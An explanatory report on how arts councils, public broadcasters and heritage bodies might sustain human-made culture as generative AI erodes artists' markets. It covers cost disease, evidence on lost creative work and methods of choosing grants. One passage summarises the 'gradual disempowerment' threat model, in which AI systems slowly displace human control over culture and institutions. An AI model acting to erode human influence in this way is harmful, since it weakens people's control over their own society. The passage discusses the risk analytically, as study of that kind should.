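# Public funding of the arts, broadcasting and heritage as a way to sustain human culture after automation

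## Arts councils, public broadcasters and heritage bodies, and what automation asks of them

Governments in most rich countries pay for part of the culture their citizens see, hear and read, mainly through three kinds of institution. An arts council is a public body that distributes government or lottery money to artists and arts organisations. A public broadcaster has a legal duty to serve the public and draws all or part of its income from public money or a compulsory fee. (A state broadcaster is one the government controls directly.) A heritage body is a library, archive, museum or fund that preserves cultural works and gives people access to them. All three pay for things that ticket sales, advertising and private buyers would not support on their own.

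Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, music or video on request, raises two questions about these institutions. Could they keep people making culture once machines can supply most of it cheaply? And could the work they fund and preserve shape the values that later AI systems learn? Their founders had neither question in mind, because people then wrote both subsidised plays and the commercial alternatives.

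### How the three institutions work

Arts Council England had an income of £843 million in the year to March 2025. According to the government's *Arts Council England Review* (2025), £578 million of this came from central government and £250 million from the National Lottery. The culture secretary appoints nearly all fifteen members of its governing National Council, usually for four years, but does not choose who receives the money. Five area councils decide which organisations join a "National Portfolio" and make recommendations to the National Council. The present portfolio runs until 2028 and has 985 members, including theatres, orchestras, dance companies, galleries and museums. Individual artists and community groups can apply separately for project grants from lottery money.

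The BBC is funded through the television licence, which a household needs to watch any channel live or to use the BBC's streaming service, iPlayer. A licence has cost £180 a year since April 2026. The BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026) reports net licence revenue of £3,879 million for 2025/26, more than four times the income of Arts Council England, with 23.3 million licences in force at the end of the year. The revenue goes into the government's general account, and the culture department then pays the BBC a matching sum as a grant.

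A board of fourteen runs the BBC: a chair, one member for each of the four UK nations, five other non-executives and four executives, including the director-general. Ministers help choose the chair after an open competition, but the *BBC Charter* bars board members from seeking or taking instructions from ministers and requires the BBC to be independent in its editorial and creative decisions. An arts council mostly pays other people to make things and leaves them to find an audience, whereas the BBC makes or commissions programmes and also delivers them. Its services reach 81% of UK adults every week.

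The British Library, the national library of the United Kingdom, is a heritage body that receives a grant from central government. It also receives new books, journals and newspapers through legal deposit, the legal duty to give a national library a copy of what is published. Its staff therefore do not have to decide whether a British novel deserves a place in the collection. Readers can use the collection now, and later generations will inherit it.

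Other collections grow by selection, for example through the Acceptance in Lieu scheme, which lets the heirs to an important painting or archive give it to the nation instead of paying inheritance tax. Arts Council England runs the scheme's panel and makes the decisions on the culture secretary's behalf, so the body that funds new work also helps to preserve old work.

### Origins and the arm's length principle

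According to the Science Museum Group's *British Broadcasting Corporation*, the General Post Office set up the BBC in 1922 as a private company, the British Broadcasting Company, funded at first by a royalty on the sale of radio sets. A licence fee of ten shillings followed in 1923. In 1926 the government accepted a committee's advice to replace the company with a non-commercial corporation under a royal charter, a founding document that the monarch grants. The corporation started work on 1 January 1927, and its present charter expires at the end of 2027.

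The Arts Council of Great Britain grew out of the Second World War. Canada's Royal Commission on National Development in the Arts, Letters and Sciences studied its history closely in *A Council for the Arts, Letters, Humanities and Social Sciences*, because the commissioners were looking for a model. The blackout had closed theatres and galleries, and people missed them. In early 1940 a private charity, the Pilgrim Trust, gave £25,000 to keep the arts going, and a Council for the Encouragement of Music and the Arts formed to spend it. Three months later the Treasury offered £50,000 if others would match it. By 1942 the Treasury was paying for everything, and in June 1945 the government announced that the council would become permanent.

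Its chairman was the economist John Maynard Keynes, who explained the plan in a BBC broadcast in July 1945. No new government was in place yet, and the two main parties were arguing over whether to nationalise industry. Keynes promised that nobody would nationalise the arts. He argued that an artist's work is by nature free and unregimented, and that an official body's task was "not to teach or to censor, but to give courage, confidence and opportunity". Keynes drafted the royal charter and died at Easter 1946, a few months before the king granted it.

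The education minister, Ellen Wilkinson, told Parliament in March 1946 that she was responsible for ensuring that the council spent its grant on the purposes for which Parliament had provided it. How the council applied the money in detail was "a matter within the discretion of the Council itself" (Hansard, 1946). The grant was £235,000 that year, with £320,000 planned for the next.

Under this division of labour, known as the arm's length principle, government sets the budget and the legal purpose but does not choose which works to fund. Frayling, in *Is Keynes's dream still alive?* (2007), described the government's part as "money, policy and silence". The Canadian commissioners approved of the arrangement. In 1951 they rejected proposals for a ministry of fine arts and recommended a Canada Council that would answer to Parliament for its spending without becoming a government department.

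The United States came to a similar arrangement later and more cautiously. When Congress set up the National Endowment for the Arts, it declared in the *National Foundation on the Arts and the Humanities Act of 1965* that support for the arts was "primarily a matter for private and local initiative". The Endowment's chairman normally had to wait for an advisory council's recommendation before approving or refusing an application. In most cases, a grant to a group could cover no more than half of a project's cost, so other funders had to support the work too. Federal officials could not direct or control the institutions that received money. Congress gave as one of its reasons that democracy needs education that makes people "masters of their technology and not its unthinking servant".

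Supporters of the arm's length principle expect it to prevent political censorship and the growth of a state-approved art. It also spares politicians from having to answer for works that the public hates. Its weakness is that ministers still set the amount of funding, define its purposes and appoint the people in charge. The critic Raymond Williams made this point in 1979 when he remarked that a body usually directs its own arm, and *Distance or Intimacy?* starts from that remark.

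Accounts differ on how far British ministers have interfered in the arts. Frayling, who chaired Arts Council England at the time, said in 2007 that he knew of no attempt by central government to interfere directly with the content of the arts. Baroness Hodge, in *Arts Council England*, an independent review of December 2025, heard strong criticism of the previous government's perceived interference in the last round of portfolio funding. The culture secretary, Nandy (2026), in *Hodge Review of Arts Council England*, accepted all of Hodge's recommendations, including one to maintain and strengthen the arm's-length principle.

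### Four roles for the state

Public money can reach artists without passing through an arts council. In their 1989 chapter *The Arm's Length Principle and the Arts*, Harry Hillman-Chartrand, a former research director of the Canada Council, and Claire McCaughey compare four roles that a state can play in supporting the arts.

A Facilitator state funds the arts by giving up tax revenue. Donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income, so their tastes decide which museum or opera house gains, and the state sets no artistic standard. In the United States, the example of this model, tax relief still supplied two-thirds of public support for the fine arts after the National Endowment for the Arts had been running for two decades. The state cannot steer this money, some of which helped to rebuild Versailles.

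In a Patron state, such as the United Kingdom, the government sets the total arts budget and an arm's length council distributes it, generally on the advice of a peer panel of artists and specialists. The panel judges applications on professional excellence, and the usual complaint is that this is elitist. In 1983 an angry member of the public set fire to a submarine that the sculptor David Mach had built from used tyres on London's South Bank with £50,000 from the Arts Council.

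An Architect state funds the arts through a ministry of culture, whose officials decide what to fund, often as part of social policy. Hillman-Chartrand and McCaughey put France in this group and used the Netherlands as their main case. The Dutch government wrote arts institutions into its regular budget and guaranteed visual artists an annual income, so they did not have to depend on sales. This model risks stagnation. Dutch theatre audiences grew so unhappy with the work their taxes funded that they threw tomatoes and smoke bombs.

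An Engineer state owns the means of making art and supports only art that meets a political standard. The Soviet Union became one in 1932, when Stalin's government imposed socialist realism, which required art to be realist in form and socialist in content. Official unions expelled artists who did not conform, and those expelled were no longer recognized as artists. Hillman-Chartrand and McCaughey class the Soviet state of the previous fourteen years as an Architect that rarely censored anything.

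Real governments mix these types. Chartrand (2019), in *Funding the Fine Arts*, found that national systems had grown more alike since the 1980s, and added a Custodian role, in which the state keeps archives, museums and libraries.

The typology is also useful for thinking about automation, though its inventors did not plan this, because its roles differ in where an artist's income comes from. In a Patron state, a grant tops up earnings from audiences and private buyers. If those earnings disappear, the grant has to become most of the artist's living, and the Patron state becomes more like the Dutch Architect, with the same risk of stagnation. The funder also gains much more power to decide, through its rules and judges, who can work as an artist and what gets made, whereas at present a painter whom the panel turns down can still try to sell paintings.

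### Four claims

The case for relying on these institutions after automation has four steps. Each can fail while the others hold.

The starting assumption is that automation removes market income from human cultural work. If advertisers and games studios can get acceptable illustrations for almost nothing, fewer of them will hire illustrators. This could be wrong, or true only of some trades, because buyers may keep paying extra for work they know a person made. Live performance already has a separate problem, cost disease, in which work whose productivity cannot rise tends to become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. A theatre may therefore need a larger subsidy for reasons unrelated to AI.

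Even if the market for human work collapsed, public money might not be enough to keep people making culture. Hodge proposed a programme of around £30,000 a year each for up to 500 emerging and mid-career individuals. The full programme would come to about £15 million a year, less than 2% of Arts Council England's income, and would support a cohort of promising artists but far from a whole profession. Grants might also fail if artists took the money and had machines do the work, or if nobody came to see the results. Some of the funding might be unnecessary, since plenty of people write poems and sing in choirs without a grant.

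The proposal also assumes that public institutions can preserve what people make. National libraries have long done this for print. They could still fail through lack of money, copyright restrictions that keep people from using the collection, or capture, meaning control by a government, party or interest group for its own ends. Preserving existing work would not make up for a failure to fund new work, because a culture can be well archived and still stop growing.

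Last, future AI systems would have to learn values from that record. How they might do so depends on how developers build language models, the AI systems that produce text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer adjusts the model's internal settings so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a very large body of text, which includes web pages, books, computer code and synthetic text generated by other AI models. Predicting how a character in a novel will react to a betrayal takes some grasp of how people generally write about betrayal, and literature could pass on values in this way. In post-training, the later stages, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards the responses that people or other models rate highly, until it follows instructions and behaves as the developer wants.

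A preserved novel would normally be used in pretraining, as a tiny part of the training data. Its influence on the model could be negligible, post-training could override it, or the developer might never obtain the novel. None of this would weaken the argument for paying novelists. Conversely, a government convinced that AI systems learn values from human writing would have a reason to fund and archive it even when writers were earning well.

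### Three goals

People who defend public funding against automation may be defending the livelihoods of artists, the involvement of people in making culture, or the supply of human material to AI systems. These aims call for different measures. A guaranteed income protects a composer's livelihood even in a year when she finishes nothing. A town choir keeps forty people making music without paying any of them. An AI developer that needs human prose can license the works of dead authors, which doesn't support living ones, or pay contractors to write passages that no audience will read.

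Funders have long had to balance professional livelihoods against wide participation. The 1965 Act provided for grants to help artists reach professional standards and, separately, for workshops for amateurs and students. The aim of Arts Council England's current strategy, *Let's Create*, is a country where "the creativity of each of us is valued", and many people who spoke to Hodge thought the council had let artistic excellence slip while pursuing it. One of them had almost finished the application form before reaching a question about what would be on stage. Supplying material to AI systems would give these bodies another purpose when they already struggle to reconcile the ones they have. It would also add AI developers as users, whose needs may have little in common with an audience's.

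## How automation changes the market for human-made culture

The best-known economic case for subsidising the arts is sixty years old and concerns the cost of making art. Generative AI changes that case and adds another problem, artists losing paying clients.

### Cost disease

In 1966 the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why a well-run orchestra can need a bigger subsidy every year. Their example was the string quartet. BRiGHTBLACK, in *AI Protected Creative Practice*, restate it: a quartet written in the eighteenth century still needs four musicians and roughly the same time to rehearse and perform. (BRiGHTBLACK is a British arts company whose directors trained as economists.)

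Suppose a concert takes L hours of work at an hourly wage w, and so costs wL. Elsewhere in the economy, output per hour grows at a rate g per year, and competition for workers raises wages at the same rate. Musicians could take other jobs, so concert promoters have to offer roughly the same rise. A factory can pay the higher wage without raising its prices because each hour yields more goods, but the concert still takes L hours. After t years it costs wL(1 + g)^t, and its cost relative to factory goods has risen at the rate g.

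If the relative cost rises by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years. For example, a concert that needs 100 hours of work at £20 an hour costs £2,000. Tickets bring in £1,600 and a funder adds £400. Thirty-five years later, with other prices unchanged, the wage is £40 and the concert costs £4,000. If ticket income has grown by 1% a year, it is about £2,270, so the funder must provide about £1,730, more than four times as much as before.

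If wages double and the cost of putting on a concert doubles with them, audiences could cover the increase themselves, because a seat that used to cost half an hour's pay would still cost half an hour's pay at twice the price. The subsidy has to grow faster than wages only when spending on concerts grows more slowly than incomes.

The economist Tyler Cowen rejected the theory of cost disease in a 1996 article, *Why I Do Not Believe in the Cost-Disease*. Recording lets one performance reach millions of people, so each listener now requires far fewer hours of playing. This objection is good for music in general but weaker for concert halls, where the number of seats is fixed.

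Automation can also speed up some of an arts company's work. BRiGHTBLACK spent about 64 working days in 2025 on funding bids that failed. They say a bid used to take three days to a week and now often takes three to five hours with software they built with AI. They want artists to automate this kind of administration, but not rehearsal or artistic judgement. But the saving comes only once. If administration makes up 30% of a theatre's costs and AI halves it, total costs fall by 15%, and eight years of 2% wage growth would cancel the saving.

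### When output rises and wages do not

In the derivation, g is the growth of both output per hour and wages. Baumol and Bowen could treat the two as equal because producing more made each worker's time more valuable. Automation can make them differ. The cost of a concert follows wages, so how that cost changes depends on whether machines help workers or replace them.

If machines make people more productive at their jobs, wages may rise faster than before. If they rose 5% a year, the relative cost of a concert would double in about fourteen years, and theatres' existing problem of rising costs would get worse. If machines do the jobs themselves, output can grow rapidly while employers have little reason to compete for human workers. Wages then stay flat, and a musician's time gets no more expensive. But audiences have no more to spend either, unless they own shares in the machines or receive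 some of the proceeds through taxes and benefits.

When machines take over paid creative work, artists have difficulty finding people to pay them. Consider an illustrator who earns £30,000 a year, £24,000 from clients and £6,000 from grants. If she loses half her client work to machines, her grant has to triple to £18,000 to keep her income the same, even though her hourly rate and the time she needs for a drawing have not changed. A funder who had planned only for rising wages would not have budgeted for this increase.

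### Lost work in translation and illustration

Translators faced cheap machine competition before most other cultural workers. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation app. Where people used the app more, fewer translators had jobs. Places that take up an app quickly may differ in other ways, so the researchers checked the result with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects use of the app but should not otherwise affect translators' employment. They estimated that by 2023 there were around 28,000 fewer translation jobs than there might otherwise have been.

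According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' earnings relative to the average peaked at about the time their numbers stopped growing quickly, and more recently their numbers have fallen. The early translation app was much worse than a professional but still took work from translators, because many customers needed only the gist. Narrators and dubbing actors also work to a client's brief and now compete with synthetic voices, though their losses are less well measured.

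*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professionals conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety per cent said that generative AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, 75% that it had made their jobs or clientele less secure, and 54% that it had lowered their income. These shares probably overstate the damage to the profession, because the researchers recruited most people through online communities and told them that the survey concerned AI's effect on their work. The survey also had no comparison group, and 99% of respondents disliked generative AI.

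Studies of online platforms rely less on what artists report about themselves. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large marketplace for stock images. In December 2022, the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but would keep them out of certain markets (Goldberg 2026, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*). Goldberg and Lam compared changes in the open and closed markets to remove trends common to both. They found that AI images replaced human ones and crowded out their production, leaving human sellers worse off. Buyers gained as the quality and variety of images on sale rose.

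*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* studies artists on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, who did not adopt AI as a main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators posted significantly less and viewers bookmarked their work less often. Comic artists were less affected, because comics need a consistent style across panels. Image generators have since become much better at this, so the protection may have been temporary.

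On DeviantArt, another art-sharing site, digital artists who did not use AI posted 21% fewer works per month after the site introduced its own image generator, compared with makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts. Some of them may have drawn just as much but kept their work offline so that AI developers could not train on it. The drop is therefore stronger evidence that the public could see less of their work than that they made less.

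### Crowded shelves in fiction and music

Buyers of stock images could see an AI label, but self-published novels on Amazon often have none. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 of these novels, all genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched them to daily sales. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. In a fifth of them, the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text. These books earned less than average at launch, taking 11.3% of launch revenue, but their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The best-selling one sold 80,431 copies.

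The effect on human authors appears in what books earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. Between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025, these average earnings fell in seven of eight genres for novels with no AI text. They rose by 35% in the fantasy, supernatural and horror genre, which AI had reached latest and least. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This is weaker evidence because the sample starts with books released in January 2023, so it begins almost empty and then fills with ageing titles, which would lower revenue per title even without AI.

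The comparison of launches avoids this flaw but cannot establish the cause, because genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. If the cause is AI, human novelists are losing money to books that sell worse than theirs, because there are so many of those books. The effect is probably strongest where readers want more of something familiar. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a book consists of rare phrases that already occur in a few other books. The average was 41.6% for bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37.2% for self-published bestsellers without any, and 19.1% for novels that had won or been shortlisted for literary prizes. Arts councils tend to support books more like those in the last group.

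In music, supply has grown even faster, with much less effect on listening. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (The Star, 2026) put the figure at around 75,000 in April, up from 10,000 little more than a year earlier. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts. If 85% are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would be 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

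Deezer helps to keep the number low by removing the tracks it detects from its recommendations and its editors' playlists. It may also miss some tracks, because in 2025 its detector recognised only the output of certain tools (Michigan Public, 2025), though the company has since worked to widen its reach. The count also leaves out songs that people make with some help from AI. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives the share of new music that used AI in July 2026.

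### A revenue forecast and the figures since

The most pessimistic estimate for musicians comes from CISAC, the international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, which commissioned it from the consultancy PMP Strategy and published it in 2024. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* puts 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028, a cumulative loss of €22 billion over five years. "Music creators" here means songwriters and leaves out recording artists, as Complete Music Update's *AI generated music will suck €4 billion a year away* points out.

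Royalties have kept rising, by 6.6% in 2024 to €13.97 billion (CISAC, 2025) and by 11.3% in 2025 to about €15.5 billion (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*). About 52% of the 2025 increase came from one new member, an American collecting body whose figures CISAC had not counted before. Without it, growth was roughly 5.4%, a little slower than in 2024. Revenue from recorded music, a separate measure, rose by 6.4% to a record $31.7 billion in 2025 (Beach, 2026, *Music Industry Hits Record $31.7B as Artists Go Direct-to-Fan*).

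None of this refutes the forecast, because PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) measures the loss against an imagined 2028 without generative AI. Songwriters could collect record royalties and still earn a quarter less than they would have. The forecast's assumptions are easier to check. CISAC expects AI music to take around 20% of streaming platforms' revenue by 2028, but on Deezer it accounts for only 1–3% of streams, many of them fraudulent. CISAC also expects AI to take around 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which sell background tracks for films and advertisements. That seems more plausible, since their customers are much like the buyers of stock images.

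### The preference for human work

The losses would be smaller if people paid extra for work they knew a person had made, and they do seem to care whether a person made it. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) cites a finding by Małecki and colleagues that people appreciate an artwork less when it carries an AI label, regardless of its quality. The label changes only what viewers believe about the work's origin, so part of their enjoyment must depend on that belief.

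*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries want labels on music made wholly or partly with AI. Among streaming users, 41% would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier, and three-quarters think their playlists contain none. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. One track is a low threshold, and people who switch services may not be typical, but many listeners are clearly wrong about what they play. In the 2025 edition of the survey, 97% could not tell the AI songs from the human one in a blind test.

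A preference for human-made work can support artists only if buyers know what they are buying. In *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI*, Makridis (2026) concludes that credible proof of human origin becomes valuable if audiences value human-made work. Publishers already treat origin as important. Hachette, for example, cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it to be largely AI-generated. Some illustrators in the survey by Jiang and colleagues had clients who chose them partly because they did not use AI, and one said the spread of AI images had brought in more customers.

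People may like AI-made work less without being willing to pay more for human-made work. In a survey by Deezer (2025), 69% said that fully AI-generated music should earn lower payouts than human music. This is an opinion about how a platform should divide its money, and people can hold it without paying anything themselves. A price premium is most likely where the maker is part of the purchase, as with a live concert, a signed print or a novel by a favourite author. By contrast, an insurance company that needs a picture of a happy family for its website has little reason to care who made it.

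Dean (2023) argues in *AI is not the real enemy of artists*, an essay for the Ethics Centre in Australia, that artists who work to a commercial brief face most of the threat from AI. The few who live on grants or sell to collectors are safer, because their buyers pay partly for the artist's name, and amateurs have no income to lose.

### Gradual disempowerment

Even if every artist finds a way to earn a living, people could still lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this could happen through a long series of small improvements in AI, without any machine seizing power, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

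Until recently, a song or a story could not exist without a person to make it, and could not spread unless other people chose to sing it, print it or pass it on. Culture therefore had to stay tolerable to people, on the whole and over time. The need for human participation created this safeguard without anyone designing it, an effect that Kulveit and colleagues describe as implicit alignment between a social system and human preferences.

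Automation gradually removes the need for people to make and choose culture. Machines write more of the songs, recommendation software chooses more of what people hear, and AI assistants may come to read and summarise for them. Each step can be convenient for the person who takes it. But once few people are making or choosing works, the ones that spread no longer have to suit people. They might instead suit advertisers, a government, or the quirks of the software that chooses them. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of human influence over culture, politics and the economy can reinforce one another, since economic power shapes the stories a society tells, and those stories shape its politics and economy. People who had also lost wages and political influence would find it hard to regain control of their culture.

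Culture's dependence on people was never a strong safeguard of their interests. People wrote war propaganda and founded murderous cults, and these spread because other people chose them. At most, the argument shows that a culture that needs people to carry it on cannot go against their interests forever.

It also matters whether people must make culture themselves or only choose it. The readers who bought AI-written romances on Amazon were still choosing, and if they go on getting what they like, machine authorship alone may do little harm. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that consumer choice is one of the controls that AI can weaken. As a mild example, Deezer's decision to drop AI tracks from its recommendations affects what millions of people hear, and most of them will never notice. That decision favours human musicians, but another company could use the same power to favour AI music.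 Funders who pay artists therefore solve only part of the problem unless people also find and choose the artists' work.

### What a subsidy would be for

Cowen has argued for decades that markets sustain culture well. *In Praise of Commercial Culture* (1998) argues that rich commercial societies support more kinds of art than princes or ministries did, because artists with many possible buyers don't have to please any particular one, and small groups with unusual tastes can find someone to serve them. Automation could strengthen this case by making most goods cheaper and people broadly richer, which would leave them more to spend on concerts and handmade things. But the case depends on artists having many buyers and on ordinary people receiving some of the new wealth. If neither holds, artists will depend on grant panels and have to please them.

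Amateurs make culture without grants, which weakens the case for subsidy. Dean expects their numbers to grow if the wealth from AI pays for a basic income or a shorter working week. But amateurs can more easily sing in a choir or write a book of poems than stage an opera, which needs singers who have trained for years and an orchestra that rehearses in the daytime.

Economists usually defend a subsidy by pointing to a benefit that buyers do not pay for. An artist's lost income does not by itself justify a subsidy on those grounds. Customers of the stock-image marketplace got better and more varied pictures, and according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Goldberg and Lam conclude that their findings do not support a ban on generative AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether society as a whole lost anything, since readers may gain from cheaper and more plentiful books. Paying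 illustrators to keep producing generic office scenes would protect their incomes, but a direct income payment would do that just as well and leave them free to draw something else.

Commercial work has also supported art that never had much of a market, though its buyers didn't intend this. An advertising job could pay for the months a painter spent on her own pictures, and a young illustrator could learn to draw by doing routine commissions. When such jobs disappear, so does this support. A public funder has a stronger reason to replace it than to replace the advertisements, and can do so with grants for training and for artists' own projects.

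Self-published novels need a different remedy, because the problem there is that machine-written books crowd the market and conceal how they were made. Honest labels and limits on how many titles one account may upload might help human novelists more than grants would, at little public cost. A theatre in an economy where wages are rising still has the problem that Baumol and Bowen described, and needs a grant that grows with wages. A funder who takes gradual disempowerment seriously would also have to ask how many people each grant brought into making or choosing the work. A play with a large cast of townspeople and a full house would meet that standard better than a symphony that nobody hears, even if the composer was well paid.

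## How public funders choose what to support

Once a funder has decided what a subsidy is for, it has to choose between applicants and refuse many good ones. Arts councils mostly do this by inviting applications and judging them against published criteria.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a choreographer wants £40,000 to make a dance piece with retired miners and perform it in their town. Her application for a National Lottery Project Grant goes through the stages described in Arts Council England's *Guidance for applicants* (2024).

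Staff first check that the applicant is eligible. She must be an adult based in the UK, have a bank account in exactly the name on the form and propose work in a supported discipline, such as dance, theatre or literature. She can't claim for anything she has already bought, or budget for a profit. Staff don't assess the merits of her proposed dance if she breaks any of these rules.

Staff then look for risks in her timetable, partners and budget. One "major" risk ends the application. A "moderate" risk leads to a condition, so she might have to confirm the hall booking before any money arrives.

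If she passes, staff appraise the application, and a panel that usually meets every two weeks compares it with others. Its members ask whether the project has a clear creative idea, the miners helped design it, everyone will earn a fair wage and enough money is coming from elsewhere. Under the strategy in force in 2024, they also considered how far the project would advance the council's goals.

The people on this panel are Arts Council employees, not choreographers. According to Hodge, panels of artform experts in England lasted until 1998/99. The Canada Council still asks committees of artists to judge applications.

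A strong application can still fail because the panel also balances its grants. It may favour people and places that have received little funding, and it tries to cover a range of disciplines. Arts Council England's *Support if your project is not funded* gives this balancing as a standard reason for refusing an application that was good enough to fund.

If the choreographer's application succeeds, she usually receives £20,000 at the start, £16,000 after a progress report and £4,000 after a final report. The council audits a sample of projects. Receipts and reports can show that a performance took place, but not whether a person or a machine composed the music. If the council rejects her application, she can complain about how staff handled it but cannot appeal against the decision.

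More people consider bids to join the National Portfolio. The area councils weigh artform, location, diversity and size, and the National Council decides every award above £1 million. Hodge's team read the minutes of the last round and found careful discussion, but could not work out why the council had cut funding for English National Opera while also ending touring grants to Welsh National Opera and Glyndebourne. Together, such decisions can do great damage to one artform even when each applicant is considered carefully.

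### Four ways to choose

Some arts councils choose what to support by methods other than a peer panel. The main alternatives take at least part of the decision away from experts.

| Method | Who decides | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer panel | Artists and specialists | Work that other professionals admire | Judges disagree, or favour the people and styles they know |
| Purchase by rule | Publishers, with a committee that can refuse a book | Finishing a book that a publisher accepts | Writers without a publisher get nothing, and costs rise with the number of books |
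| Matching private money | Donors, customers and investors | The ability to raise money | Grants follow private wealth |
| Lottery | Chance, after an eligibility check | Being eligible and applying | The best entry has the same chance as the weakest eligible one |

The case for peer panels is that artists can recognise good work before the public does. Much of the evidence on how well experts agree comes from science, where researchers have given the same proposals to different judges. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) had new reviewers assess 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, half of which had won funding. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for a coin toss.

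Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to judge 25 medical research proposals and found no agreement among those who read the same one. This suggests that experts cannot reliably rank good proposals, which is most of what a panel does when money is short. The study gives little evidence about whether they can spot bad ones, because all 25 proposals had eventually won funding.

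Finalists in the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels play in an order drawn by lot. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, found that pianists who played on the first evening tended to rank lower. Talent cannot explain this, because the draw was random. Pianists with a better rank also had more successful careers, even when luck had produced the rank, so expert judges can create reputations as well as recognise them.

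Norway supports novelists by buying their books. Since 1965 its arts council has bought copies of most new Norwegian fiction from participating publishers and sent them to public libraries. For much of that time it bought about 1,000 copies of each adult title, though the number has since fallen. The council buys a book unless a committee rejects it as too weak. The novelist does not have to write a proposal or explain how the book will serve a strategy.

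A scheme in which an arts council buys copies of new books relies on publishers to keep the number of titles manageable. If the council pays £15 a copy for 1,000 copies, each title costs £15,000, so 200 titles cost £3 million and 2,000 would cost £30 million. The expense of editing and printing each book has discouraged publishers from submitting too many. Machine-written novels weaken that restraint, and a council facing ten times as many titles would have to cap its purchases or give its selection committee much more power to refuse books. The scheme gives nothing to writers without a publisher.

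Requiring applicants to find part of the budget themselves gives part of the decision to people outside the funder, because somebody other than an official must also think the project worth paying for. For example, a record label or music venue that applies to Arts Council England's new Music Growth Fund must find, in cash, at least 25% of a budget of up to £40,000, or at least 50% of a budget of up to £100,000, according to *Apply for the Music Growth Package* (2026) by the BPI, which represents British record companies.

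Outside backers may be as good at judging projects as experts. Mollick and Nanda (2016), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, compared expert opinions of theatre projects with the decisions of donors on a crowdfunding site. The two groups largely agreed, and where they differed, the crowd was usually more willing to fund the project. Projects that only the crowd had liked turned out no worse than those that both had liked. However, matching private gifts with public money favours applicants who know richer people. About 65% of private giving to the arts in England goes to London and the South East, so a national matching scheme would tend to send public money there too. Hodge proposes doubling the tax relief on gifts to arts events and organisations that reach audiences outside those regions.

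A lottery avoids the work of ranking applications and prevents favouritism. Ireland used one to choose artists for its pilot basic income. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for some of its research grants since 2013, after reviewers remove unsuitable proposals. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) reports that 63% of the council's surveyed applicants accepted a draw for those grants, but only 40% for other types. Several preferred a mixed system that would fund outstanding proposals directly and use the draw for the rest. This fits the evidence that panels are better at separating good proposals from bad than at ranking the good ones.

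A lottery suits a one-year grant to a poet better than the core funding of an orchestra, which cannot hire players on the chance of winning again. If software can write an acceptable application in minutes, a lottery will also attract many people with little interest in making anything, which will worsen everyone else's odds unless the eligibility check is strict.

### Repeat winners and missing applicants

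Arts organisations that already have public money are much more likely to get it again. For the portfolio that began in 2023, 1,730 organisations asked for just over £2 billion over three years, and 985 (57%) shared £1.34 billion, according to Museums Association's *ACE announces big changes to national portfolio investment programme* (2026). But Hodge reports that more than 70% of the portfolio stays the same from round to round, or at least 690 of the 985 members.

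The previous portfolio had about 830 members. If all of them reapplied, 83% kept their places, while the other 900 applicants won at most 295 places, a success rate of about a third. If some members did not reapply, the gap between the two success rates was wider. Members may be better than newcomers, but unlike newcomers they have had years of public money to help them improve.

The current round was due to end in 2027, but the council extended it by a year and invited existing members to apply for the extra money. The Art Newspaper (2025) reported that this would frustrate galleries and others that had hoped to join in 2027. The next round lasts from April 2028 to March 2033. Hodge recommended five-year rounds so that organisations could plan ahead, but an organisation that misses the next round may wait until 2033 for another chance.

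Public money has also concentrated in London. Stark, Gordon and Powell (2013) estimated in *Rebalancing Our Cultural Capital* that central government and the Arts Council spent about £69 a head on culture in London and £4.60 in the rest of England. The London figure includes spending on national museums, which draw visitors from everywhere. The Arts Council has since moved some of its funding out of London.

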